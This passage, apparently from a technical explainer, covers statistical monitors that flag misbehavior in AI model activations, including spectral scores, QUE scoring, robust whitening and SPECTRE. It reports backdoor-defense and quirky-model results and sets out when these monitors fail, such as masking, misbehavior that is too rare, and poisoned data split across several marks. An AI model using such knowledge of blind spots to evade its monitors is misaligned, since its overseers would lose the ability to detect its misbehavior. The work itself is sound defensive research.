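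The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with finite variance σ², at most a fraction σ²/t² of examples lie more than t from the mean. Setting t to σ/√ε makes this bound ε, so at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from that group's mean. If the two means are 2σ/√ε apart, a threshold halfway between them therefore misclassifies at most a fraction ε of each group.

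This version of the result assumes the means and covariances are known exactly. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues prove a similar result with 10 in place of 6, provided the number of examples is at least on the order of d/ε times a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions.

### How much variance chance can produce

The guarantee is much stricter than most uses require. An example shows what the method can do in a more ordinary case. The pool has 10,000 examples with 100 activations each, and we assume for now that the trusted set is so large that whitening is exact. The normal examples follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. The other 100 examples, or 1% of the pool, are misbehavior. They have the same variance, but their mean is 5 standard deviations away from the normal mean in a single direction.

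The shift is easier to detect in the pool's variance than in its mean. It moves the mean by only 0.05, while chance alone moves the mean of 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions by about 0.1. By the mixture identity, the true variance in the shifted direction is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 1.25, compared with 1 in every other direction.

The builders do not know which direction that is, so they have to search all of them. If they had picked one direction in advance, the variance measured from 10,000 normal examples would typically be within about 0.014 of 1. But the top eigenvector is the direction that happens to look most spread out, and the largest of many chance deviations is much bigger than a typical one. Marčenko and Pastur worked out how far the eigenvalues of pure noise spread in 1967, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recounts. With γ = d/n, the number of dimensions divided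 by the number of examples, the largest is close to

noise edge = (1 + √γ)².

Here γ is 0.01 and the noise edge is 1.21. An observed eigenvalue of 1.15 would therefore not be evidence of excess variance, although the same variance in a direction chosen beforehand would be overwhelming evidence. The noise edge is higher when there are fewer examples per dimension. For 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples, it is 2.91, even though every true variance is 1.

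What happens to a real excess on top of this noise is the subject of the spiked covariance model, in which the true variance is the same in every direction except a few, the spikes. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), Johnstone introduced the model, and Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered its central result, now called the BBP transition. Write β for the excess variance, which is 0.25 in the example. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the behavior for large samples in many dimensions. If β is greater than √γ, then

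observed eigenvalue = (1 + β)(1 + γ/β),

squared overlap = (1 − γ/β²) / (1 + γ/β).

The squared overlap measures how well the computed direction matches the true one. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If β is √γ or less, the observed eigenvalue is at the noise edge and the squared overlap is 0, so the computed direction contains no information about the true one.

In the example, √γ is 0.1, and the excess of 0.25 is well above it. The observed eigenvalue is about 1.30, above the noise edge of 1.21. It is larger than the true value of 1.25 because the top eigenvector tilts slightly toward noise that increases the measured variance along it. The squared overlap between this eigenvector and the true direction is about 0.80.

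The usual derivation assumes a Gaussian signal, but here the signal is a few examples that have all shifted by the same amount. The formulas still apply, because *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the same results for a fixed pattern added to Gaussian noise, which describes a shifted minority well.

The calculated edge is only a guide for real traffic. *Mathematics of Data Science* warns that counting the eigenvalues above it is often too simple, because real noise may be far from Gaussian and real samples are finite. The transition is also gradual in a sample of fixed size, and *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) describes it as a rising probability of losing the direction. Even a pool with no misbehavior has a top direction, so some check is necessary. A sensible one is to set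 aside part of the trusted set, whiten it as if it were a pool, and measure its top eigenvalue.

### What the direction adds to distance

The fixed monitor for this example would be the Mahalanobis distance, which after whitening is the ordinary distance from the mean. It performs badly because it adds up the variation in all 100 directions. The squared distance of normal examples averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A shift of 5 adds 25, so misbehavior averages 125. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% requires a threshold near 136, and most of the misbehavior falls below it.

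The spectral score leaves out the other 99 directions. The computed direction is slightly off, so the shift along it is about 4.5 (5 times the square root of 0.80). Normal examples have a standard deviation of only 1 along this direction, so a threshold of about 2.6 on either side gives the same false positive rate.

| Score | Misbehavior caught at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
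| Mahalanobis distance | about 26% | 0.87 |
| Spectral score | about 97% | 0.998 |
| Spectral score, if the true direction were known | about 99% | 0.9996 |

These figures are for new examples from the same distribution. In another 10,000 examples, each detector would raise 99 false alarms, but the distance would find 26 of the 100 cases of misbehavior and the spectral score would find 97. Misbehavior would make up about a fifth of what reviewers read if they used the distance, and about half if they used the spectral score.

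The advantage disappears when misbehavior is too rare. At ε = 0.1%, the excess variance β is only 0.025, a quarter of the smallest excess detectable with a pool of 10,000 examples. Detection requires β to exceed √(d/n), so n must be greater than d/β², or about 160,000 examples.

| ε | Pool size | Cases of misbehavior in the pool | Squared overlap | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
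| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 160 | 0 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 200 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 98% |

Random flagging would achieve a catch rate of 1%. For the pools of 10,000 and 160,000 at ε = 0.1%, the Mahalanobis distance is the better detector because it catches 26% of misbehavior, however rare the misbehavior is. This is another reason to keep a fixed monitor running.

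Here too, misbehavior that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as much data, because the required pool size is proportional to 1/ε². It is also proportional to the number of dimensions. With the 4,096 activations of Llama 3.1 8B instead of 100 dimensions, the minimum would be about 67,000 examples at ε = 1% and 6.6 million at 0.1%. The size of the shift matters even more, because the required pool size is inversely proportional to its fourth power. If the misbehavior lay 10 standard deviations away instead of 5, the minimum of 160,000 would drop to about 10,000. Finding a layer where misbehavior stands out more can therefore help more than collecting months of extra traffic.

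### Why the 2018 condition asks for a much larger shift

With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the condition that Tran and colleagues proved requires |Δ|² to be at least 600, a shift of 24.5 standard deviations. The example needed only 5. The condition is stricter because it covers the worst case in two respects.

First, it allows the examples to have any distribution with a limited variance. Under Chebyshev's inequality, a range must extend 10 standard deviations either side of the mean to guarantee that at most 1% of examples fall outside it. For a Gaussian distribution, 2.6 is enough. The means of two groups must therefore be 20 standard deviations apart for their ranges not to overlap, and the remaining 4.5 of the 24.5 allows for error in the direction.

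Second, the condition assumes only that normal variance is at most 1, so it could be close to 0 along the shift and 1 in some other direction. The excess along the shift would then have to be more than 1 for the shift to become the top direction, which at ε = 1% takes a shift of about 10. After exact whitening, normal variance is 1 in every direction, so an excess of 0.25 already stands out.

The stronger assumptions can fail because activations can have much heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, meaning that extreme values are more common. A threshold of 2.6 might then flag far more than 1% of normal traffic. Builders should set the threshold by scoring trusted examples that they did not use for whitening, rather than using a formula.

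### How the trusted set limits the search

Exact whitening requires the true covariance of normal traffic, but the builders have only an estimate. Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022), in *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*, showed that whitening with a covariance estimated from clean samples adds further noise, which later steps have to correct for. Their analysis assumes at least as many clean samples as dimensions.

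*Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (2015) gives the price in terms of detection. Let c be the number of dimensions divided by the size of the pool, and y the number of dimensions divided by the size of the trusted set. A direction can be detected only if its true variance exceeds

(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

The noise edge is the square of this number. If the trusted set is unlimited, y is 0 and both formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

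Suppose the trusted set in the example has 10,000 examples, as many as the pool. The minimum detectable variance rises from 1.10 to 1.15, and the noise edge from 1.21 to 1.33. The observed eigenvalue also rises, to about 1.37, so the direction is still detectable but by a much smaller margin. The estimate of the direction will be less accurate, and the spectral score will catch less than 97%. Builders who kept using 1.21 as the noise edge would find "excess" directions in normal traffic.

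With only 1,000 trusted examples, the minimum detectable variance is 1.48, so the builders cannot detect the direction, whose true variance is 1.25. Collecting more traffic would not fix this, because even an unlimited pool would lower the minimum only to 1.46. With an unlimited pool, they would need at least 2,500 trusted examples to detect the direction, and about 170,000 for misbehavior at ε = 0.1%. When there are too few trusted examples for the number of dimensions, they can shrink the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix, as *DUP* does with its clean calibration data. This makes whitening more stable but does not add information missing from the trusted set.

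### Several kinds of outliers and the QUE score

A single direction is enough only if all the misbehavior shifts the activations the same way. Suppose whitening is again exact and the pool of 10,000 contains two kinds of misbehavior, making up 2% and 1% of it. Each kind shifts the activations by 5 standard deviations, and the two shifts are at right angles. The top direction is close to the shift from the more common kind, so the spectral score on that direction alone catches about 99% of that kind but only about 1% of the other, no better than random flagging.

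Robust statisticians had met this problem while trying to estimate the mean of contaminated data. One standard algorithm, the filter, finds the direction in which the data vary most, discards the examples with extreme projections on it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. Dong, Hopkins and Li point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that an adversary can spread the bad examples over many perpendicular directions. The filter must then find these directions one by one, which in the worst case takes as many rounds as there are dimensions.

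Their solution is to use all the directions at once and give more weight to those with more variance. If the covariance matrix of the whitened pool has eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the quantum entropy score, or QUE score, of an example z is

QUE(z) = w₁((z − z̄) · v₁)² + w₂((z − z̄) · v₂)² + …, where wⱼ = exp(αλⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αλₖ).

The weights add up to 1, and α is a number the builders choose. Dong and colleagues write the same score in matrix form as (z − z̄)ᵀU(z − z̄), where U = exp(αS) / tr exp(αS), S is the covariance matrix of the whitened pool, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The two forms agree because exp(αS) has the same eigenvectors as S, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by exp(αλ).

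The exponential weights solve an optimization problem whose aim is to favor directions with high variance without putting all the weight on one of them. Dong and colleagues maximize α times the weighted average of the eigenvalues plus the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is largest when all the weights are equal. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights constrained to add up to 1, makes log wⱼ equal to αλⱼ plus a constant, so wⱼ is proportional to exp(αλⱼ). The method's name comes from the matrix version of entropy, which physicists use in quantum mechanics, but the method does not involve quantum computers.

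The two extremes of α give familiar scores:

- At α = 0, every exponential is 1 and every weight is 1/d. The score is then the squared distance from the mean divided by d, which on whitened data ranks examples almost exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.
- As α grows, the weight of any direction j relative to the top one is exp(−α(λ₁ − λⱼ)), which shrinks to 0 whenever λⱼ is smaller than λ₁. Only the top direction is left, and the score becomes the spectral score.

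At intermediate values of α, an example scores high if it is extreme in any direction where the pool varies too much. For practical use, Dong and colleagues recommend dividing the covariance matrix by its largest eigenvalue and then setting α = 4. The table gives approximate catch rates for the pool with two kinds of misbehavior, calculated for Gaussian data at a 1% false positive rate.

| Score | 2% kind caught | 1% kind caught |
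|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (α = 0) | 26% | 26% |
| QUE score (α = 4) | 90% | 60% |
| Spectral score, top direction only | 99% | 1% |
| Squared projections on both directions above the noise edge | 97% | 94% |

The QUE score avoids the blind spot of the spectral score, but here it does worse than keeping both directions that pass the noise threshold. After the division by the largest eigenvalue, α = 4 gives one direction at most about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of another. In this pool the top direction gets only about four times the weight of an ordinary one, so the 98 ordinary directions together still add a lot of noise. With only one kind of misbehavior, as in the original example, the QUE score would catch roughly 70% and the spectral score 97%. With thousands of activations and weak signals, builders would probably need a larger α.

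The QUE score is more attractive than a strict cutoff when the noise threshold is unreliable, or when misbehavior is spread over many directions and some fall just below the threshold. It still gives some extra weight to those weaker directions, which a cutoff would discard.

### Tests of the QUE score

Dong and colleagues compared the scores on three kinds of data with known outliers. The first was synthetic data in 128 dimensions, with outliers in several directions. The second was word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words' meanings. The normal words came from a Sherlock Holmes novel and the outliers from Wikipedia articles. The third was CIFAR-10 images, some of which had a "dead" pixel set to a fixed value. Each group of outliers had a different dead pixel. For the words and images, they whitened the data with a separate clean sample (another part of the novel and about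 5,000 other images), as described above for a trusted set and a pool.

On all three, the QUE score had a higher average AUROC than both the squared distance and the spectral score over a wide range of α. On the synthetic data, as the number of outlier directions grew, its lead over the spectral score increased and the best α became smaller. The image experiment used raw pixels, on which the spectral method had failed in 2018. The experiments differ in other ways, but whitening probably explains part of the improvement. It shrinks the directions in which all pictures vary, such as overall brightness, which makes a fixed value in a single pixel more noticeable.

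The score did worse on a standard dataset of internet advertisements, in which 10% of the examples were outliers. To match earlier work, Dong and colleagues did not whiten this data.

| Method | AUROC on internet advertisements |
|---|---|
| Spectral score | 0.539 |
| QUE score (α = 4) | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest (isolates examples with random splits) | 0.702 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.723 |
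| Local outlier factor (compares density with that of neighbors) | 0.853 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.855 |

The outliers in this dataset were easy to identify individually because most of them were far from any other example. In the synthetic data, by contrast, outliers were closer to their nearest neighbors than normal examples were to theirs. Methods based on shared directions are useful when bad examples look unremarkable individually but stand out as a group. When each example of misbehavior is strange by itself, a distance-based monitor is simpler and may work better.

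QUE scoring need not be too slow for use at the scale of language models. The exact score requires a full covariance matrix and its exponential, which Dong and colleagues computed for about 1,000 dimensions without special effort. They also developed an approximation whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data, and ran it in 8,192 dimensions, twice as many as a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has. Whitening can be slower, since it normally requires inverting the trusted covariance matrix. On the CIFAR-10 images, they whitened only the 30% of directions with the most normal variation and still got some improvement over the simpler scores. That shortcut may be less suitable for weak signals, because it skips the directions with little normal variation, where full whitening would make misbehavior stand out.

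## Estimating normal variation without a clean sample

Whitening requires a measure of normal variation, and a trusted reference set may be too small or too old to provide one. The pool is larger, more recent and mostly normal, so the detector's builders could try to estimate normal variation from it instead. This would also help with some distribution shifts. For example, if all users start writing longer prompts, an estimate from the current pool includes that change in normal variation, whereas with an old trusted set the change looks like excess variance. But misbehavior in the pool also affects the estimate, and can distort it enough that the detector misses that misbehavior.

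### How misbehavior hides itself

In the earlier pool of 90 normal examples and 10 at (7, 3), the ten points are 2.83 from the normal mean when measured with the trusted covariance. They are only 2.0 from the pool's mean when measured with the pool's own covariance, because they pull the mean toward themselves and raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 1.62. Statisticians call this effect masking. Even if the points were ten times as far from the normal mean, they would be only 2.98 from the pool's mean. When distance is measured with the pool's covariance, a tight cluster that makes up a share ε of the pool can never be more than √((1 − ε)/ε) from the pool's mean, which is 3 when ε is 0.1.

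For a single activation, the median largely solves the problem. If 10% of the values are bad, they can move the mean by any amount, but the median of Gaussian data by only about 0.14 standard deviations. When the median is taken separately for each of many activations, these errors add up to a distance of 1.4 in 100 dimensions and about 9 in 4,096. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions have this weakness. The Tukey median avoids it by taking every direction into account, but is intractable to compute in general.

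Discarding the examples farthest from the center does not work either. In 100 dimensions, a typical normal example is about 10 standard deviations from the center, so bad examples at that distance don't stand out. If they make up 10% of the pool and all lie in the same direction, they move the mean by one standard deviation.

### Removing the examples that distort the estimate

Diakonikolas and Kane's solution relies on the fact that an estimator only has to find the bad examples that together distort the estimate. Bad examples scattered in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the mean by δ, bad examples that make up a share ε of the data must lie δ/ε away on average in some direction, which adds at least δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example above, δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the variance rises by about 10, and the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix reveals the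 direction.

The filter, the algorithm that QUE scoring was designed to speed up, uses this fact. When normal data have a variance of 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples, and find the direction of greatest variance.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project the examples onto that direction and find a distance beyond which there are more of them than a Gaussian distribution would produce.
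4. Remove the examples beyond that distance, or give them less weight, and return to step 1.

Each round also removes some normal examples, but the analysis shows that it can remove more bad examples than normal ones. Some bad examples may remain at the end, but they cannot have moved the mean far if no direction has too much variance.

Estimating the covariance is harder, because the builders do not know the normal variance and so cannot tell when the measured variance is too large. The filter therefore compares the average fourth power with what a Gaussian of the same variance would produce. Suppose 95% of the values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% are split equally between −5 and 5. The overall variance is 2.2 and the average fourth power is 34.1. Gaussian data with a variance of 2.2 would have an average fourth power of 3 × 2.2², or about 14.5, so some of the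 extreme values did not come from the Gaussian. In many dimensions, the filter finds the quadratic combination of activations whose variance most exceeds the Gaussian prediction, then removes the examples for which that combination is extreme.

This calculation assumes the examples have a mean of zero. To meet that assumption, the builders can pair up the examples, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2, which leaves the covariance unchanged. They then whiten the original examples with the resulting covariance estimate and use the simpler filter to estimate the mean. Pairing nearly doubles the contamination rate, because one bad example contaminates the whole pair.

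### The guarantee and its price

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) proved error bounds for these estimates on Gaussian data that hold even if an adversary inspects the data and replaces a share ε of the points with arbitrary ones. The error in the covariance, in units of normal variation, is at most on the order of ε log(1/ε), and the error in the mean is at most on the order of ε√log(1/ε). Neither bound grows with the number of dimensions.

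More data cannot eliminate the error. When a fraction ε of the examples is bad, two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by about ε overlap so much that an adversary can make the two pools identical by adding different bad examples to each. No method can then tell which mean is correct. If we assume only that normal data have bounded variance, and not that they are Gaussian, the unavoidable error in the mean grows to the order of √ε, which is ten times ε when ε is 1%.

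The guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 4,096 activations and ε = 1%, that is about 170 billion examples. If the covariance is already known, estimating the mean takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or about 40 million. Theoretical results suggest that no efficient algorithm can estimate the covariance robustly with far fewer than d² examples. A clean sample can be much smaller, because the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d.

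In practice, the estimates can be good with less data, but the filter needs tuning. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the filter removed no outliers at all in many realistic cases, so they adjusted the cutoff until it removed between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the data. This requires a rough value for ε. In tests on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions and ε at 5%, the covariance estimate was almost as accurate as one computed from the clean examples alone.

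They also added noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotted along its two main directions of variation, the original data resembles a map of Europe. The filter recovered most of the map but also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey. A robust estimate of normal traffic may likewise treat a rarely used language or an unusual profession as contamination.

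### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, combined robust estimation with QUE scoring to defend image classifiers against backdoors. As in the plain spectral method, the defender has no clean images and works with a trained network's activations for one label at a time. The method has five steps:

1. Reduce the activations from 4,096 dimensions to k, by keeping the k directions in which they vary most.
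2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with the robust filters.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Compute a QUE score for each image, with α = 4.
5. Remove the 1.5εn images with the highest scores and retrain the network on the rest.

Here n is the number of clean images with the label, and ε is the ratio of poisoned images to clean ones, so εn is the number of poisoned images. When contamination is low, ε is close to the poisoned share of the pool. For example, with 125 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, ε is 2.5% and the poisoned share is 2.4%.

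Hayase and colleagues also changed the QUE score slightly by subtracting 1 from every variance before scaling. At α = 4, the top direction therefore always gets about 55 times the weight of a direction with exactly normal variance, even when the top direction's variance is only slightly above normal.

Whitening helps here because the backdoor often shows up in a direction where clean images vary little. Hayase and colleagues made detection harder by dividing the poisoned images into groups and giving each group a different mark. At test time, the attacker applies all the marks at once.

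They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by marking pictures of trucks and labeling them as deer. The table shows the share of marked test images that the network misclassified as deer.

| Marks | Poisoned images | No defense | Plain spectral method | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
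| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the plain method made matters worse by discarding roughly 190 clean images and no poisoned ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between the two methods is far too large for that.

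SPECTRE did not always work this well. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of labels. With 125 poisoned images and three marks, the method removed at most one poisoned image for three of the nine pairs. They suspect that in these cases the network had already merged its representations of clean and poisoned images by the layer they examined, which would leave little difference for any whitening to amplify.

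It also removed none of the poisoned images when there were only 15. This hardly matters for a backdoor defense, because 15 images were too few to plant a working backdoor, and the model misclassified fewer than 2% of marked test images even without a defense. Misbehavior in deployment traffic can matter even when it is rare, and 15 cases of an agent deleting evidence are a problem even if they are too few for a detector to learn from.

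### What each step contributes

Hayase and colleagues tested whether robust estimation was necessary by either dropping the whitening step or whitening with the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data, while keeping the other steps. The table shows how many of 125 poisoned images each version removed.

| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 51 | 124 |
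| Three pixels | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One periodic pattern | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Altered deer with correct labels | 79 | 124 | 125 |

The full results give counts one or two lower for some of these tests, which does not affect the comparison. Ordinary whitening can still catch some poisoned images because masking limits their distance from the mean but does not reduce it to zero. Robust whitening has less of an advantage when the backdoor leaves a strong trace. With 500 poisoned images and one pixel, the version without whitening removed 471 and the full method removed all 500.

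The QUE score also helped. In that 500-image test, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 poisoned images, while the QUE score left none. The poisoned images varied in many directions, and the top direction was about 36 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned means. In a test with three marks and only 62 poisoned images, the squared distance did worst, leaving 22 poisoned images, while the other two scores left 5 each.

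### Choosing the number of dimensions

Reducing the dimensions makes robust estimation feasible, but there are still too few samples to satisfy the theorem. With 50 dimensions and ε at 2.5%, k²/ε² is 4 million, while each label had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE's success is therefore an experimental result that the theorem's guarantee does not explain.

No single number of dimensions, k, worked for every attack. One attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85 dimensions, while another with 500 required at most 55. A weak backdoor adds little variance, so if k is too small, the reduced data may not include the direction that separates the poisoned images. If k is too large, the reduced data includes directions in which clean images have heavy tails, and the robust estimate fails.

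Hayase and colleagues choose k by trying many values. For each one, they run the whole method, compute the covariance of the remaining images, use it to whiten all the images (including the removed ones), and average their QUE scores. They keep the k with the highest average. If the method has removed the poisoned images, the remaining ones give a good measure of normal variation, and the poisoned images get high scores when measured against it.

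| Choice of k | Poisoned images removed, average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same average also identified the attacker's target label in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. Builders of misbehavior detectors could try comparing task types this way, though harmless clusters can also raise the score.

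### A proof for a simplified setting

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) later provided a theoretical justification. It studied federated learning, in which a server trains a model on data that stay on many users' devices, and some of those users may be malicious. Its theorem assumes that the activations of clean and poisoned data each follow a Gaussian distribution and that, after whitening, the poisoned data vary less than the clean data in every direction.

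Poisoned data whose mean is |Δ| standard deviations from the clean mean add about ε|Δ|² to the variance in that direction, while the robust covariance estimate has an error on the order of ε log(1/ε). Both terms have a factor of ε, so the added variance exceeds the error once |Δ| is larger than a constant times √log(1/ε), however small ε is. The top direction is then close to the direction of Δ, and a cutoff along it removes most of the poisoned data. For any chosen power m, a large enough shift reduces the remaining contamination to at most a constant times εᵐ.

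This requirement is much weaker than the 2018 condition for the plain spectral method, under which the shift must grow in proportion to 1/√ε. At ε = 1%, √log(1/ε) is 2.1, while the older condition requires a shift of 24.5. The comparison is rough because the new theorem doesn't specify its constants. The theorem also requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples, or ten billion for 100 dimensions and ε = 1%. Its proof covers only scoring by the top direction, whereas SPECTRE in practice uses α = 4.

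Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which the simpler methods fail. The clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and the poisoned data all lie a short distance from the center along that one. Without whitening, the top direction is one of those in which the clean data vary widely, and the poisoned data lie near the center along it. Removing extreme examples then discards only clean data, which raises the poisoned share. Ordinary whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so the top direction is essentially random. The case proves only that the simpler methods can fail, and a large clean sample would solve it just as well.

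In their experiments with continuous training and 3% of users malicious, every existing defense they tested, including SPECTRE, eventually let the backdoor through, because the defenses missed a few poisoned updates each round and the effect accumulated. They addressed this by training a second model from scratch on filtered data and stopping early, before it learned the backdoor. Missed cases could accumulate in a similar way if builders repeatedly add traffic that has passed the filter to their trusted set.

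### Assumptions about the pool

The hardest assumption for deployment traffic to meet is probably that normal data form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. SPECTRE comes closer to meeting it by treating each label separately, so images of deer are compared only with other images of deer. A chatbot's traffic has no such labels and mixes many topics, languages and tasks, so heavy tails or small clusters in normal traffic look like contamination. Splitting the traffic by task might help, but it leaves fewer examples in each group.

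The method also assumes that most of the pool is normal. If most of it were misbehavior, a robust estimate of normal variation would be based on the misbehavior, and the normal examples would be flagged. The assumption is safe for a released model's traffic as a whole, but less safe for a narrow slice of it. For example, if a model cheats on most tasks of one type, an estimate from those tasks alone would include cheating in the normal range.

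The builders also need a rough value for ε, both to tune the robust filters and to decide how many examples to remove. In three attacks that Hayase and colleagues examined, removing more than εn examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones SPECTRE caught, so overestimating ε mainly removes extra normal examples, while underestimating it leaves misbehavior in the pool. SPECTRE removes 1.5εn examples even from a clean pool, so the builders cannot use it to determine whether there is any misbehavior.

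### Code models and unknown contamination rates

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) shows how much such choices matter outside image classification. It tested the plain spectral method, without robust whitening, on models that summarize Python functions. The backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as safely loading from disk. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

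The study compared 28 settings of the defense, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the activations and the share of data removed. Earlier work usually used ten directions and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after retraining.

| Trigger | Data poisoned | Usual setting | Best of the settings tried |
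|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed code | 10% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Code that varies at random | 5% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Code that varies at random | 10% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, both settings stopped all three attacks. Across all nine attacks, the best setting lowered the success rate by an average of 28 percentage points. The study reports an improvement of about 40 points, but that average covers only six of the nine attacks. Even 28 points is optimistic for a real defender, because finding the best setting meant retraining the model and measuring whether the attack still worked.

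The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions, and 97.8% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions was slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error. The result at 1% agrees with SPECTRE's finding that weak signals lie outside the first few directions. With activations from CodeBERT, the poisoned examples the method missed tended to be longer and more complex than those it caught. Whitening might reduce this interference from length and complexity, but the study did not test it.

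A defender who does not know the poisoning rate can instead choose a cutoff from the scores themselves. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for poisoned fine-tuning data in language models, scores each example by how evenly its gradient (the change to the weights that training on the example would make) spreads over different directions. It then places the cutoff in the valley between the low and high scores. On three question-answering datasets, it removed every poisoned example, even when the attacker knew how it worked. However, on one of the three, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean.

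## Checking the method on language models with planted misbehavior

SPECTRE's results come from image classifiers and may not hold for language models. Testing this means planting misbehavior in a language model, comparing its traffic with a trusted set, and counting how much of the misbehavior the detector catches. EleutherAI ran the closest direct test, using what it calls quirky models.

### How the quirky models work

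*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 12 datasets for training quirky models. A quirky model is trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer by accident.

One dataset asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people. In the rows published in *Quirky Models and Datasets*, the correct answer for Leiria in Portugal is yes, but Bob answers no. The correct answer for Enola in the United States is no, but Bob answers yes. Bob's answers in these rows fit a rule of saying yes to any city in a very populous country.

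In the original experiments, detectors that had seen only Alice's easy questions averaged an AUROC of 0.95. But those questions all contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was missing. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. Their test set used the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each type. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection by Mahalanobis distance harder, or no easier, on every task except modular addition.

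The experiments used two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned separately on each task. The fixed detectors used only the trusted set. The pool-based detectors also used the test set, without labels showing which examples were Bob's. The main pool-based detector was the QUE score, with whitening based on the trusted set.

### How much the pool helped

On Mistral, the QUE score had a mean AUROC of 0.936. Mahalanobis distance had a mean of 0.871 in EleutherAI's first research update and 0.816 in the later paper, which does not explain the difference. The fairer comparison is between 0.936 and 0.871, since both figures combine the layers and cover the same nine tasks. The paper gives no task-by-task Mahalanobis scores for Mistral that combine the layers. Its QUE results match the update's task by task, but its Mahalanobis results do not. On the population task, for instance,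 the Mahalanobis average over single layers is 0.635 in the update and 0.867 in the paper.

The table gives the scores for each task. Mistral's Mahalanobis results come from the update. An asterisk marks tasks where Llama did not properly learn Bob's rule.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, QUE | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, QUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
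| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517* | 0.622* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532* | 0.571* |
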